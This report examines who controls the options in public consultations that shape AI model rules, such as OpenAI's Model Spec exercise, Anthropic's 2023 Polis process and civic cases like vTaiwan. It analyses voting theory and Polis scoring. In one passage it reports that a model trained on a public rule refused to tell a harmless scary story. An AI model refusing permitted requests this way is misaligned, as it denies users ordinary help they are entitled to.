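# Taking the choice of options away from AI developers: open submission, committees chosen by lot and rotating curators

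## Why does it matter who writes the options?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write documents that set out how those models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. This report calls these documents "model rules". Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish model rules and that little independent guidance exists on writing them. Microsoft published its own in September 2026. A month later, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values (faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care), as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

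Some developers have asked members of the public what the rules should contain. Usually the developers have also written the questions and the possible answers, so the people they asked could only choose among options they had no part in drafting.

### Model rules and public input

Developers use the rules in training. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 and began using it to train Claude in 2023. In this method, the model critiques and revises its own responses against written principles, so that training relies less on human ratings (Fortune, 2026). Automated feedback then rewarded outputs that matched the text and penalised those that departed from it, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's site. The early constitution was a short list of principles, while its 2026 successor explains at length why Claude should behave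 in certain ways. Anthropic uses the new version at several stages of training, including to produce synthetic training data and rank candidate responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. A sentence in the rules can therefore influence the model through example conversations that fit it or through higher scores for answers that comply.

Written rules don't fully determine how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, and gives reasons why the company's models still fall short of it. Training lags behind new versions of the text and cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

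Employees do most of the writing. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith are credited first on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which also credits several Claude models. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's Spec, and a group drawn from research, product, policy, legal and other departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have contributed wording, but to outsiders that is still a small group. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that research on Constitutional AI typically takes the constitution as given, which in practice may mean that a company board settled it. Regulation does not obviously change this, because developers who sign the European code could describe their model specifications as required without consulting anyone. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI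 Code of Practice*, they must describe the principles a model should follow, how it should prioritise them, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation).

Public input processes are meant to involve more people in deciding how AI models behave. The developer, or an organisation working with it, recruits participants, asks them questions or shows them example answers, collects their votes, rankings or comments, and turns the results into proposed rules. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped to draft a constitution in a process run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic then trained a model on it, as *Collective Constitutional AI* describes. OpenAI ran pilots of a similar size, in which people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, before it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*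 (2025).

### What agenda control consists of

The menu is the set of options or statements that people vote on, rank or discuss. Agenda control is the power to decide which questions people face, what goes on the menu, how each item is worded and in what order the items appear. Different people could hold each of these powers.

Suppose a developer wants the public's view on what its chatbot should do when an adult asks how to fast for ten days. Whoever frames the question could ask "How should the model protect users from dangerous diets?" or "When may the model withhold health information from adults?", and the two push people toward different answers. Someone then writes the options, which might be to decline, answer with warnings, or answer plainly. If a participant suggests that the model should first ask about medical conditions, someone decides whether to add this as a new option or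 drop it as a duplicate of the warnings. Someone also picks the wording, and "respect an adult's choice" will probably get more votes than "help an adult to starve" even if the model would do the same thing under both. Someone sets the order, which matters a lot when the list is long and people tire before the end. Finally, someone closes the list, and people can't add objections that occur to them only once they have started voting.

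Voters can reject a badly worded option, and they can sometimes see through a slanted question, but they cannot vote for an option that is missing.

### Three voters and a missing option

A small example shows how much leaving out an option can matter. A model could answer the fasting question with warnings (A), answer it plainly (B), or decline and suggest a doctor (C). Of three voters, Voter 1 ranks A over B over C. Voter 2 ranks B over C over A, and would rather get no answer than a lecture. Voter 3 ranks C over A over B.

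Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Every option loses to some other option, and the majority has no favourite. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. Whoever removes one option from the menu picks the winner:

| Option left off | Remaining vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
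| C | A against B | A, 2 to 1 |
| A | B against C | B, 2 to 1 |
| B | C against A | C, 2 to 1 |

An organiser who keeps all three options can get a similar effect from the order. If A faces B first, the winner faces C, and everyone votes sincerely, A wins the first round and C wins the second. Voters who look ahead can partly defend themselves. They can see that A would lose to C and that B would beat C, so a first-round vote for A is in effect a vote for C. Voter 1 prefers B to C, so switches to B, and B wins overall. The order still determines the result. When the organiser has deleted an option, looking ahead does not help, because nobody gains by voting insincerely between two options.

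The cycle in the example depends on Voter 2, who prefers both extremes to the compromise, A. If Voter 2 instead ranks B over A over C, the three options fall along a line from permissive to cautious, and each voter's support declines on either side of a favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot arise under this condition. Here A beats both of its rivals. The organiser has less power than before, but can still make B win by deleting A. No single deletion makes C win.

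An organiser who puts a single proposal to a vote against the current rule can get a wide range of proposals passed, even when the options differ on only one scale. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978 for votes on public spending. Suppose that caution is measured from 0 to 10, the median voter wants 5 and the current rule is at 9. The median voter will accept any proposal between 1 and 9, because it is closer to 5 than the current rule is. An organiser who wants a very permissive model can propose 1.5 and win, although a majority would have preferred 5 if it had been offered. The range widens as the current rule moves further from what people want. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, since they always have a current rule in force.

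The theoretical results for majority voting are worse when the choice involves more than one scale, as rules for a model do. We can treat every possible rulebook as a point in a space, with one axis for caution, another for how readily the model volunteers opinions, and so on. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers rulebooks closer to it. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, unless the ideal points balance around some centre in every direction, a finite series of pairwise majority votes can lead from any rulebook to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the first.

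William Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that nobody can read the outcome of a vote as the will of the people, since it depends on the voting method and on whoever controls the agenda. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases and argued that most of the alleged cycles were misreadings and that real ones are rare. McKelvey's result also assumes sincere voters and a single organiser who controls a long series of votes, and none of the AI exercises described here held such a series. It seems best to treat the theorem as an outer limit on what an organiser could do. There is reason to care about the menu whether Riker or Mackie is right, because deleting A changed the winner even when there was no cycle.

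In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised political scientists who measured power by looking at who won recorded decisions. They argued that people also exercise power by confining public debate to issues that are harmless to them, and that this can't be detected by counting wins and losses. A developer that reports how often the public agreed with its rules is producing the same kind of count.

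Fair voting rules do not solve this problem either. Bachmann and colleagues treat an AI system as a function that takes a user's input and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the system, and returns an output. They then adapt standard fairness conditions to it, including unanimity, which says that if everyone prefers output Y₁ to output Y₂, and the system can produce Y₁, it should not return Y₂. But if the developer has already ruled out Y₁, the system can return Y₂ against everyone's wishes and still satisfy the condition. They also suggest treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values and the winning set is the constitution. That would be better than deciding in a board meeting, but even an ideal voting rule can select only from the candidates that someone has put on the list.

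### A menu the developer wrote

The exercise that OpenAI published in August 2025 is a good example of a developer controlling the options, partly because the company has been open about how it wrote them. OpenAI describes the exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025), and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later released the data with more detail on the method.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could comment in their own language. OpenAI gave each of them between 5 and 20 prompts from imaginary users, with four ready-made answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain the ranking. They did not review the Model Spec itself.

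The company based its prompts on its own rulebook, choosing twelve principles of the February 2025 Spec that staff thought reasonable people might dispute, such as expressing uncertainty, refusing neutrally, and avoiding erotica and gore. This was a sensible way to find hard cases, but a participant mainly worried about something else, such as whether a company may tune a chatbot to keep people online for longer, had no prompt about it.

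OpenAI also produced the answers. According to Hitzig and colleagues, a model generated different views on the ideal answer and wrote responses simulating them, and the researchers picked four of the responses at random. The company's earlier account differs a little, describing three responses meant to span realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. In both accounts, the range of opinion in the options was a language model's approximation of the range among people.

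After ranking the answers, participants rated six criteria that a response might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria, which was their only chance to write something themselves. OpenAI did not show these additions to anyone else, so each has only its writer's rating, even if most participants would have backed it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the pre-written criteria may have anchored people's responses or missed concerns that mattered to them.

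OpenAI also controlled the wording of the rules. In one procedure, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between the participants and the Spec, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the two closer together. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. OpenAI did not ask the participants about the resulting text. It adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set others aside.

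The headline result was that participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same four answers according to the Spec. This is informative, since agreement on contested topics could easily have been lower, and OpenAI did find clear gaps on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. But the figure covers only those four answers, and would have been the same even if most participants had preferred some fifth answer to all of them. OpenAI acknowledges more generally that the prompts it selected "shaped the feedback". It reported no parallel run with options written by participants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

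A follow-up came a little closer to an open menu. The researchers had a model rewrite the most popular answers to 140 of the prompts to meet more of the criteria from the first round. They then asked 982 people, 297 of them new, to rank the rewrites against the originals and against versions with only general improvements. Answers that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons, against 50% by chance, and this held for the new participants too. The criteria therefore gave some information about what other people want, though some were pre-written rather than participants' own.

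### Ways to open the menu, and what they cost

Organisers can give up some of this control in several ways. They can let participants write short statements on which others vote agree, disagree or pass, as Anthropic did in 2023 with the online platform Polis. They can give anyone who gathers enough signatures the right to put a proposal on the menu. They can hand the drafting to a balanced panel, with seats for groups whose interests conflict. They can choose an agenda committee by sortition, a lottery usually adjusted so that the people selected resemble the population, and have it pick topics or options for others to decide on. They can appoint people or bodies as curators to select and edit the menu, and either rotate them or pair curators with opposing views. And they can publish a curation log that shows what happened to each submission and why.

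Open submission, committees chosen by lot and rotating curators all leave the developer free to reject, postpone or rewrite the outcome before it reaches training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, found clear evidence that major AI companies had explored democratic methods but little sign that they had meaningfully adopted them. Lawfare has similarly questioned whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

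Each method also has costs, and four of them come up again and again.

Adopted statements are incoherent when no model could follow all of them at once. OpenAI's data contain many such conflicts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The researchers made a coherent version by keeping at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and they say it often reflects the participants' dominant views.

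Capture occurs when an organised interest controls the menu of options, whether that interest is an outside campaign or the body that runs the process. A menu that the developer writes alone is already captured, so it is more useful to compare degrees and kinds of capture.

Spam includes duplicates, automated floods and submissions that offer nothing to decide on. Even participants recruited by the organisers submit it. Hitzig and colleagues had to remove entries such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this". A process open to anyone with an internet connection is likely to receive much more.

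The last drawback is the time it takes participants. Someone who completed all 20 prompts in OpenAI's exercise read 80 answers and rated 120 criteria, even though the company had already trimmed the options. If 1,000 people each submitted one statement and everyone voted on all of them at ten seconds each, each person would need nearly three hours. In practice people vote on only some of the statements, and whoever chooses which ones they see, or clears out the spam, has part of the control over the agenda that open submission was meant to give away.

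## What happens when participants write the statements themselves?

In 1979 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported an experiment on what people value in a job. Nearly all the respondents who had to pick from a list of five answers did so, but nearly 60% of those who answered in their own words gave an answer that was not on the list. Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, use this result to argue that researchers who write every option limit what they can learn.

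Their alternative is the wiki survey, named after Wikipedia, in which respondents vote on options and can add new ones for later respondents to vote on. Two well-known wiki survey tools are Polis, where people vote on one statement at a time, and All Our Ideas, where they choose between two. OpenAI's 2025 exercise was not a wiki survey, because it collected people's own criteria but never asked anyone else to vote on them.

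### How Polis works

Polis is open-source software that dates from 2012. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. An organiser writes a short prompt, adds some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on, and sends out a link. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who thinks a view is missing can write a new statement, which goes to other participants immediately or after a moderator approves it. There is no reply button, so participants cannot argue underneath a statement.

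The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells are empty because few people see every statement, and the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If the votes on statement 12 average +0.4, everyone who didn't vote on it gets +0.4. The software leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, since their rows would consist mostly of filled-in averages.

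A table with a hundred columns can't be plotted directly, so the software reduces it to a flat map with a standard technique called principal components analysis. The first axis is the combination of statements on which participants differ most, and the second is the combination that accounts for most of the remaining difference. People who vote alike end up close together. People who cast few votes would sit near the middle whatever they thought, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles that distance.

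The software then sorts the people on the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. It does this for two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. Participants never state a party or an identity for this purpose.

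Polis also decides which statement each person sees next, by a weighted lottery. A statement's weight rises with the share of voters who agree with it, falls with the share who pass, and is much higher when the statement is new. The newness factor starts at 9 and falls to 2 after fifteen votes. Because the software squares the result, a statement without votes gets about twenty times the weight of an otherwise equal one with fifteen. This gives late submissions a chance to be seen, but it also means that the people who wrote the formula partly control the order in which statements appear. Small and colleagues call the current formula "somewhat ad hoc".

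### Group-aware consensus

Organisers often use Polis to look for statements that appeal to every group. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement:

P = (1 + A) / (2 + N)

Here A is the number of agree votes from the group and N is the total number of votes from the group, including passes. The extra 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half before anyone has voted, and stop a single early vote from counting as 100%. Group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

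Consensus = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

If the estimates are 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in another, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the first group has 900 members and the second has 100, about 89% of all participants agree with the statement. Another statement might win 95% of the large group and only 40% of the small one. Its overall support would be almost the same, at 89.5%, but its score would be 0.38. The two statements would do about equally well in a plain majority vote.

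Passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing does, so the score penalises statements that people find hard to judge. The score also falls as the number of groups grows. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so a fixed threshold is harder to reach when the software finds more groups. The score protects only those minorities that appear on the map. If a few people differ from everyone else on an issue that neither axis captures, they will not form a group that can pull the score down.

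### Uber in Taiwan and a county plan in Kentucky

Polis became famous through a 2015 public consultation on how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process that Taiwanese civic technologists helped set up after the Sunflower protest movement. Its facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach other people. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The software also dropped people who had cast too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

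The participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it. The axis between them accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the second axis for about 6%. Both groups agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance and that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve taxis.

The wording of a statement could turn agreement into disagreement. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that taxi services could be better. An organiser who had asked only about manners would have found a divided public. Small and colleagues think that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this. They develop Polis, so they have an interest in the answer, and they don't report running such a poll for comparison. Still, the same people responded differently to the two wordings, which is fairly good evidence that it matters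 who can add a second version. Only about one participant in twenty wrote anything, however.

Ten years later, Warren County in Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, used Polis to ask residents about the area's next 25 years. The county worked with a local consultancy and with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The official results report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days, or about 131 votes each. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* gives the number of ideas as 3,940, but participants had submitted more. Eight days before the end, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that moderators had kept nearly 3,500 of about 5,500 ideas and rejected the rest, mostly because they repeated existing ones.

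PBS put turnout at about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, but it was closer to 5% of the whole county, which has about 150,000 people. That is still far more people than attend an ordinary town hall meeting. The county's leader, Doug Gorman, told PBS he could expect 23 people at one, 20 of them unhappy. But participants chose themselves and the organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how well they represented the county.

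Residents wrote the ideas but not the plan that followed. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) explains that volunteers in eight groups reviewed the public's ideas alongside their own, and the consultancy combined the groups' reports into nine priorities. One priority includes riverfront development, which Gorman said had over 80% positive feedback. The plan's summary of the nine does not mention grocery stores or traffic on Scottsville Road, both of which the results report lists among the subjects that came up a lot. Somebody had to choose among thousands of ideas, and a 25-year plan can reasonably leave out one road, but the votes gave limited help because a resident could agree with a new park, a new road and a new museum without saying which should come first.

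### Choosing between pairs

All Our Ideas deals with this problem by making people choose between ideas. The organiser asks one question and supplies some seed ideas. The site shows respondents two ideas at a time, and they pick one or answer "I can't decide", for as many pairs as they like. They can also upload an idea, which joins the pool if the organiser approves it. Since respondents cannot choose which pairs they see, someone who wants to push a favourite idea has to vote many times before it comes up.

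Salganik and Levy assume that each respondent has a hidden value θ for each idea. The probability that a respondent picks idea a over idea b is Φ(θₐ − θ_b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal values give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. Each person sees only a few pairs, so the model estimates the rest by assuming that people's values for an idea follow a bell curve around a shared average. An idea's score is the estimated chance, out of 100, that it would beat a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent.

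Salganik and Levy report two cases. From October 2010 to January 2011, the New York City Mayor's Office asked how to make the city greener, starting with 25 seed ideas. The 1,436 respondents made 31,893 choices and uploaded 464 ideas, and the office admitted 244 of them. In 2010 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mainly of rich countries, asked about the most important action to take in education, starting with 60 seed ideas. The 1,668 respondents made 28,852 choices and uploaded 534 ideas, and the OECD admitted 231 of them. Respondents had written eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas in New York's case and seven of the ten in the OECD's.

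These figures are impressive, but uploaded ideas made up 91% of the final pool in New York and 81% at the OECD. If seeds and uploads had been equally good, we would expect about nine uploads in the top ten in New York and eight at the OECD. A typical seed was about twice as likely as a typical upload to reach the top ten. Uploads also had a lower average score than seeds, but their scores were more spread out and there were many more of them.

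An invented example shows why this is enough. Suppose 25 seeds have an average score of 55 with a standard deviation of 8, and 244 uploads average 48 with a standard deviation of 12. If scores follow a normal distribution, about eight uploads would be expected to score above 70, and fewer than one seed. The officials' ideas score higher on average in this example, but a list of only their ideas would leave out nearly all of the most popular ones.

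Some of the successful uploads were new to the organisers. One proposed connecting ships in port to the electricity grid, which involved two areas that the Mayor's Office handled separately. Others put a familiar idea in blunter words. New York's top idea was to ban fracking in the city's watershed, and an official said the office would have written "protect the watershed". That vaguer phrase might also have won votes, but it would have committed the city to less.

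Neither survey used a random sample, and only a minority of respondents uploaded ideas. A limit of one idea per person would have removed nearly half of the ideas uploaded in New York, which implies that roughly one respondent in six wrote all the uploaded ideas there.

### Rules for a chatbot from 1,002 Americans

The main AI experiment of this kind used Polis. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults for rules for a chatbot. A survey company recruited them to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers wrote 21 seed statements. Seven drew on Anthropic's own rules. The others covered a wider range and included two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

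The organisers changed Polis so that participants could submit a statement only after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every statement if there were fewer than 30. This helped reduce duplicates and nonsense. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant, although the organisers give the average as 34. Moderation cut the statements to 275. Polis found two opinion groups, and the median statement had a group-aware consensus of 0.70.

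The organisers then worked down the list from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's rules. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with support of 0.9 and 0.8 in the two groups would just have missed it. After merging similar statements and rewording them as training instructions, they had 75 rules.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists these next to the company's 58. By the organisers' count, about half of the concepts overlap. The public's rules put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, on clear answers, and on access for people with disabilities, and they more often describe what the model should do than what it should avoid. The public's list lacks some of the company's rules, such as avoiding the impression of medical authority and choosing answers suitable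 for children. Most of the company's last 15 rules are about the AI's own desires, identity, power or threat to humanity, while the public's list has only a handful like these. If these risks matter as much as the developer believes, this is an argument for letting specialists write some of the options, though not all of them.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in whether they used the public's rules or the company's. Their accuracy was almost the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3% with the public's rules and 72.4% with the company's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Human raters found the two equally helpful but rated the model with the company's rules slightly more harmless, by 22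 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means it would win about 53% of direct comparisons. Both models' answers to political questions were closer to liberals' opinions than to conservatives'.

These results are from 2023 and concern models much weaker than today's. They suggest that the public's rules did not make a model less capable. They give little evidence about whether participants got what they asked for, because the organisers had no test of how well a model followed its rules and trained both models on the same set of prompts. Anthropic later called this choice of prompts "likely a mistake", since some of the public's rules may have had nothing to do with them. In one example, the model with the rule "Choose the response that is least scary" declined to tell a scary story about death, while the other model told one. Probably few of the people who voted for that rule were thinking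 of requests for scary stories.

### Did the seeds matter?

Anthropic and its partner thought the seed statements were unlikely to have materially affected the result, because 275 statements were open for voting after moderation, so only the first few voters would have been especially likely to see the seeds.

The published lists allow a partial check. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear among the 75 rules, some on their own and some combined with participants' statements. That leaves at least 66 rules without a direct source in the seeds, which supports the organisers. The seeds' success rate wasn't unusual either. It was 43%, and at most a little under half of all statements can have passed, because the median score was below the cut-off. None of the eight seeds that the organisers marked as potentially controversial survived, although one rule touches on conspiracy theories, the subject of one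 of the eight.

Five of the seven seeds based on the company's rules survived, compared with four of the other 14, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. One of the company's rules, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", appears word for word as number 18 on Anthropic's list and number 20 on the public's. Another seed became the public rule about rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, which Anthropic gives as an example of agreement between the public and the company. Part of the reported overlap therefore comes from the company's own text, which participants then voted on. The votes are still some evidence of agreement, because participants could have rejected these statements, as they did the seed asking for an AI that obeys its user.

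Indirect influence from the seeds is harder to dismiss. Under the 30-vote requirement, the first participants had to vote on all 21 seeds before they could write anything, and their statements then became examples for the people who came next. The organisers included seeds because pilot participants had been confused without them and had written out-of-scope statements. Seeds that showed people what a rule should look like probably also affected which rules they thought of. Small and colleagues also acknowledge that early statements tend to collect more votes, even though the software favours new ones.

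Settling the question would require running the process several times, with separate groups of participants and different seeds, and comparing the resulting rules. The organisers ran it only once, so the seeds' effect on the range of subjects is unknown, though they seem to have supplied few of the final rules directly.

### What the organisers still decided

Participants wrote most of the rules, but several decisions that shaped the menu remained with the organisers.

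The organisers chose who could take part. They admitted only people in the United States who said that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The organisers thought that this would not bias the sample much, as 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product takes much less interest than recently talking about the technology, so the sample probably leaned towards people who were already interested.

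They also wrote the question, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which takes for granted that the company will build the chatbot and that written rules are the right way to control it. Someone whose main concern was who should be allowed to use it had little opportunity to say so.

The choice of Polis may have mattered more than the seeds did. Anthropic says the team debated using All Our Ideas until the launch and had built a prototype. On Polis, participants can agree with every statement, and they nearly did. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The public's rules include choosing the response that is "most worthwhile", the one that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities". It is hard to disagree with any of these, and hard to see what a model would do differently because of them. In a pairwise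 vote, which All Our Ideas uses, each would have had to beat rules about privacy or honesty to rank highly.

Moderation was in the hands of the Collective Intelligence Project alone, which applied criteria that the two organisations had set in advance. Anthropic at least did not decide which criticisms of its product to remove. But the cut was deeper than in the civic consultations:

| Consultation | Submitted | Admitted | Share admitted |
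|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2010–11 | 464 | 244 | 53% |
| OECD, 2010 | 534 | 231 | 43% |
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | nearly 200 | 98 | about half |
| Chatbot rules, 2023 | 1,127 | 275 | 24% |
| Bowling Green, up to 7 March 2025 | about 5,500 | nearly 3,500 | about 64% |

A low share of accepted statements is not necessarily a sign of bias. Participants lose very little when a moderator removes a duplicate but a lot when a moderator removes the only statement of a view, and the totals do not separate these cases. The organisers removed some of the chatbot statements because they thought training could not implement them, which is a different kind of judgement from spotting a duplicate.

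Anthropic's existing document also, in effect, set the cut-off, and so determined how much the public could say. The organisers matched the public's rules to the 95 ideas in Anthropic's because they did not know whether training would work with a set of rules of a very different length. They could instead have kept every statement and given those with higher scores more weight in training, an option they mention but did not try.

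In the Collective Intelligence Project's later Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys, participants write answers to open questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. The organisers still choose the questions, and they use the answers to gauge public opinion rather than to draft rules. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) describes a design in which participants and language models help to group and rank answers while the survey is still running. A developer could use something similar to let participants merge overlapping rules, which the 2023 organisers did by hand. It would also have to check how much of the grouping the language model was doing, since a model that suggests which statements belong together would have some control over the options too.

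## What are the costs of open submission?

Every statement that organisers admit takes votes from the others, because participants give only a limited amount of time. On average,

votes per statement = (people × votes each) / statements

Admitting every submission spreads the votes more thinly, so support for each statement is measured less precisely. In the 2023 chatbot exercise, 1,002 Americans cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposed rules. The 275 statements left after moderation got about 139 votes each. If the organisers had admitted all 1,127 submissions, each would have got about 34. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p estimated from n votes. For a statement that 70% of people support, it is about 4 percentage points with 139 votes and 8 points with 34, so with 34 votes the measured support could easily come out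 at 60% or 80%.

Chance probably affected which statements entered the rules, even with 139 votes. The cut-off was a group-aware consensus of 0.723, and the median statement scored 0.70. Suppose a statement gets about 70 votes from each of two groups, and the true rate of agreement in each group is 85%. Its true score is then 0.7225, but the standard error of its measured score is about 0.05, more than twice the gap between the median and the cut-off.

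Recruiting more people doesn't necessarily get each statement more votes. If each person writes s statements and casts v votes, the average statement gets v/s votes however many people take part. In 2023 each person wrote about 1.1 statements and cast 38 votes, so 10,000 people behaving the same way would again produce about 34 votes per statement. Moderators would probably find more duplicates in the larger pool, which would raise the average a bit. The Polis consultation in Warren County, Kentucky, got about 263 votes per idea, but only because residents voted 131 times each on average. For the 1,127 chatbot statements to get 139 votes each, every participant would have had to cast about 156 votes, which takes 26 minutes at ten seconds a vote.

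### Who picks the next statement?

Nobody votes on every statement, because people come and go, new statements keep arriving, and eventually there are too many for anyone to read (Grossi 2026, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*). Software therefore has to choose what each person sees. Grossi compares the algorithms that do this with a parliament's rules of order, because they govern who says what and when. Some platforms show everyone the same ranked list, while Polis and All Our Ideas send different statements to different people.

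Polis favours statements that are new and that people agree with, and holds back those that people pass on. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, it also favours statements whose votes better predict a participant's place on the opinion map. The same organisation's *Semi Randomly* explains that divisive statements therefore appear more often. These choices are reasonable, but they affect which views participants see. The Polis developers are unsure about the penalty for passes, since people may pass on an expert's statement only because it uses technical language. This could matter a lot for model rules. If many people pass on "the model should not try to influence its own training", fewer people will see the statement, and the passes will also lower its consensus score.

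Polis publishes its formula, and People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* cites it as a good example for other platforms. Outsiders can therefore check the weights, though participants have no vote on them. A developer that ran its own platform could change what people see by adjusting a few weights, without rejecting or rewording any statements.

Late statements get fewer votes under almost any open-submission system, because early ones have longer to collect votes and compete with fewer statements at first. If statements and votes arrive at a steady rate and the software picks at random which available statement to show each voter, a statement submitted after a fraction a of the process has passed can expect the average number of votes multiplied by ln(1/a). If the average is 139, a statement submitted a tenth of the way through gets about 320 votes, one submitted halfway gets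 96, and one submitted nine-tenths of the way through gets 15.

Polis gives new statements extra weight to counter this, but most of that weight is gone after fifteen votes. The score also puts late statements at a disadvantage, because it starts the estimate of each group's agreement at one half. If four people in each of two groups vote on a late statement and all eight agree, it scores (5/6)² = 0.69 and misses the 2023 cut-off.

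### Ranking from incomplete votes

Choosing the most popular statements can produce an unfair list, even with a precise estimate of each statement's support. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, point out that if 51% of people agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, a list of the most popular statements contains only statements from the first set. They treat the list as an elected committee, so if a group is large enough to deserve one seat and its members all agree with the same statement, at least one of them should approve of something on the list.

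Checking this requires data on which statements share supporters. Suppose half the participants agree only with statement 1 and the other half agree with statements 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, and a fair list of two must include statement 1. The software can detect that statements 2 and 3 share supporters only if it shows some people more than one of the three. The 275 chatbot statements form 37,675 pairs, and 38 votes from each of 1,002 people cover each pair about 19 times. The full 1,127 submissions form 634,501 pairs, and the same votes would cover each pair about once. Admitting everything would have cut the votes per statement by a factor of four and the votes per pair by a factor of about seventeen.

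Halpern and colleagues prove that if the software decides in advance which statements each voter sees, the number of voters it needs can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. If the software adapts to earlier votes, the number grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. Their adaptive method produced approximately representative lists on real data from Polis and Reddit. The drawback is that early voters influence what later voters see, which a fixed design avoids, and an organised group could exploit this by voting early.

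When each voter sees only a few of the options, software can't carry out some voting methods, however many people vote. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) examines which methods still work, and counting first choices is one that doesn't. Suppose half the voters rank A over B over C and the rest rank C over B over A, so nobody puts B first. Now suppose instead that half rank B over A over C and the rest rank C over A over B, so half put B first. Every head-to-head comparison is a tie in both cases, so a site that shows only pairs, as All Our Ideas does, could never tell these two electorates apart.

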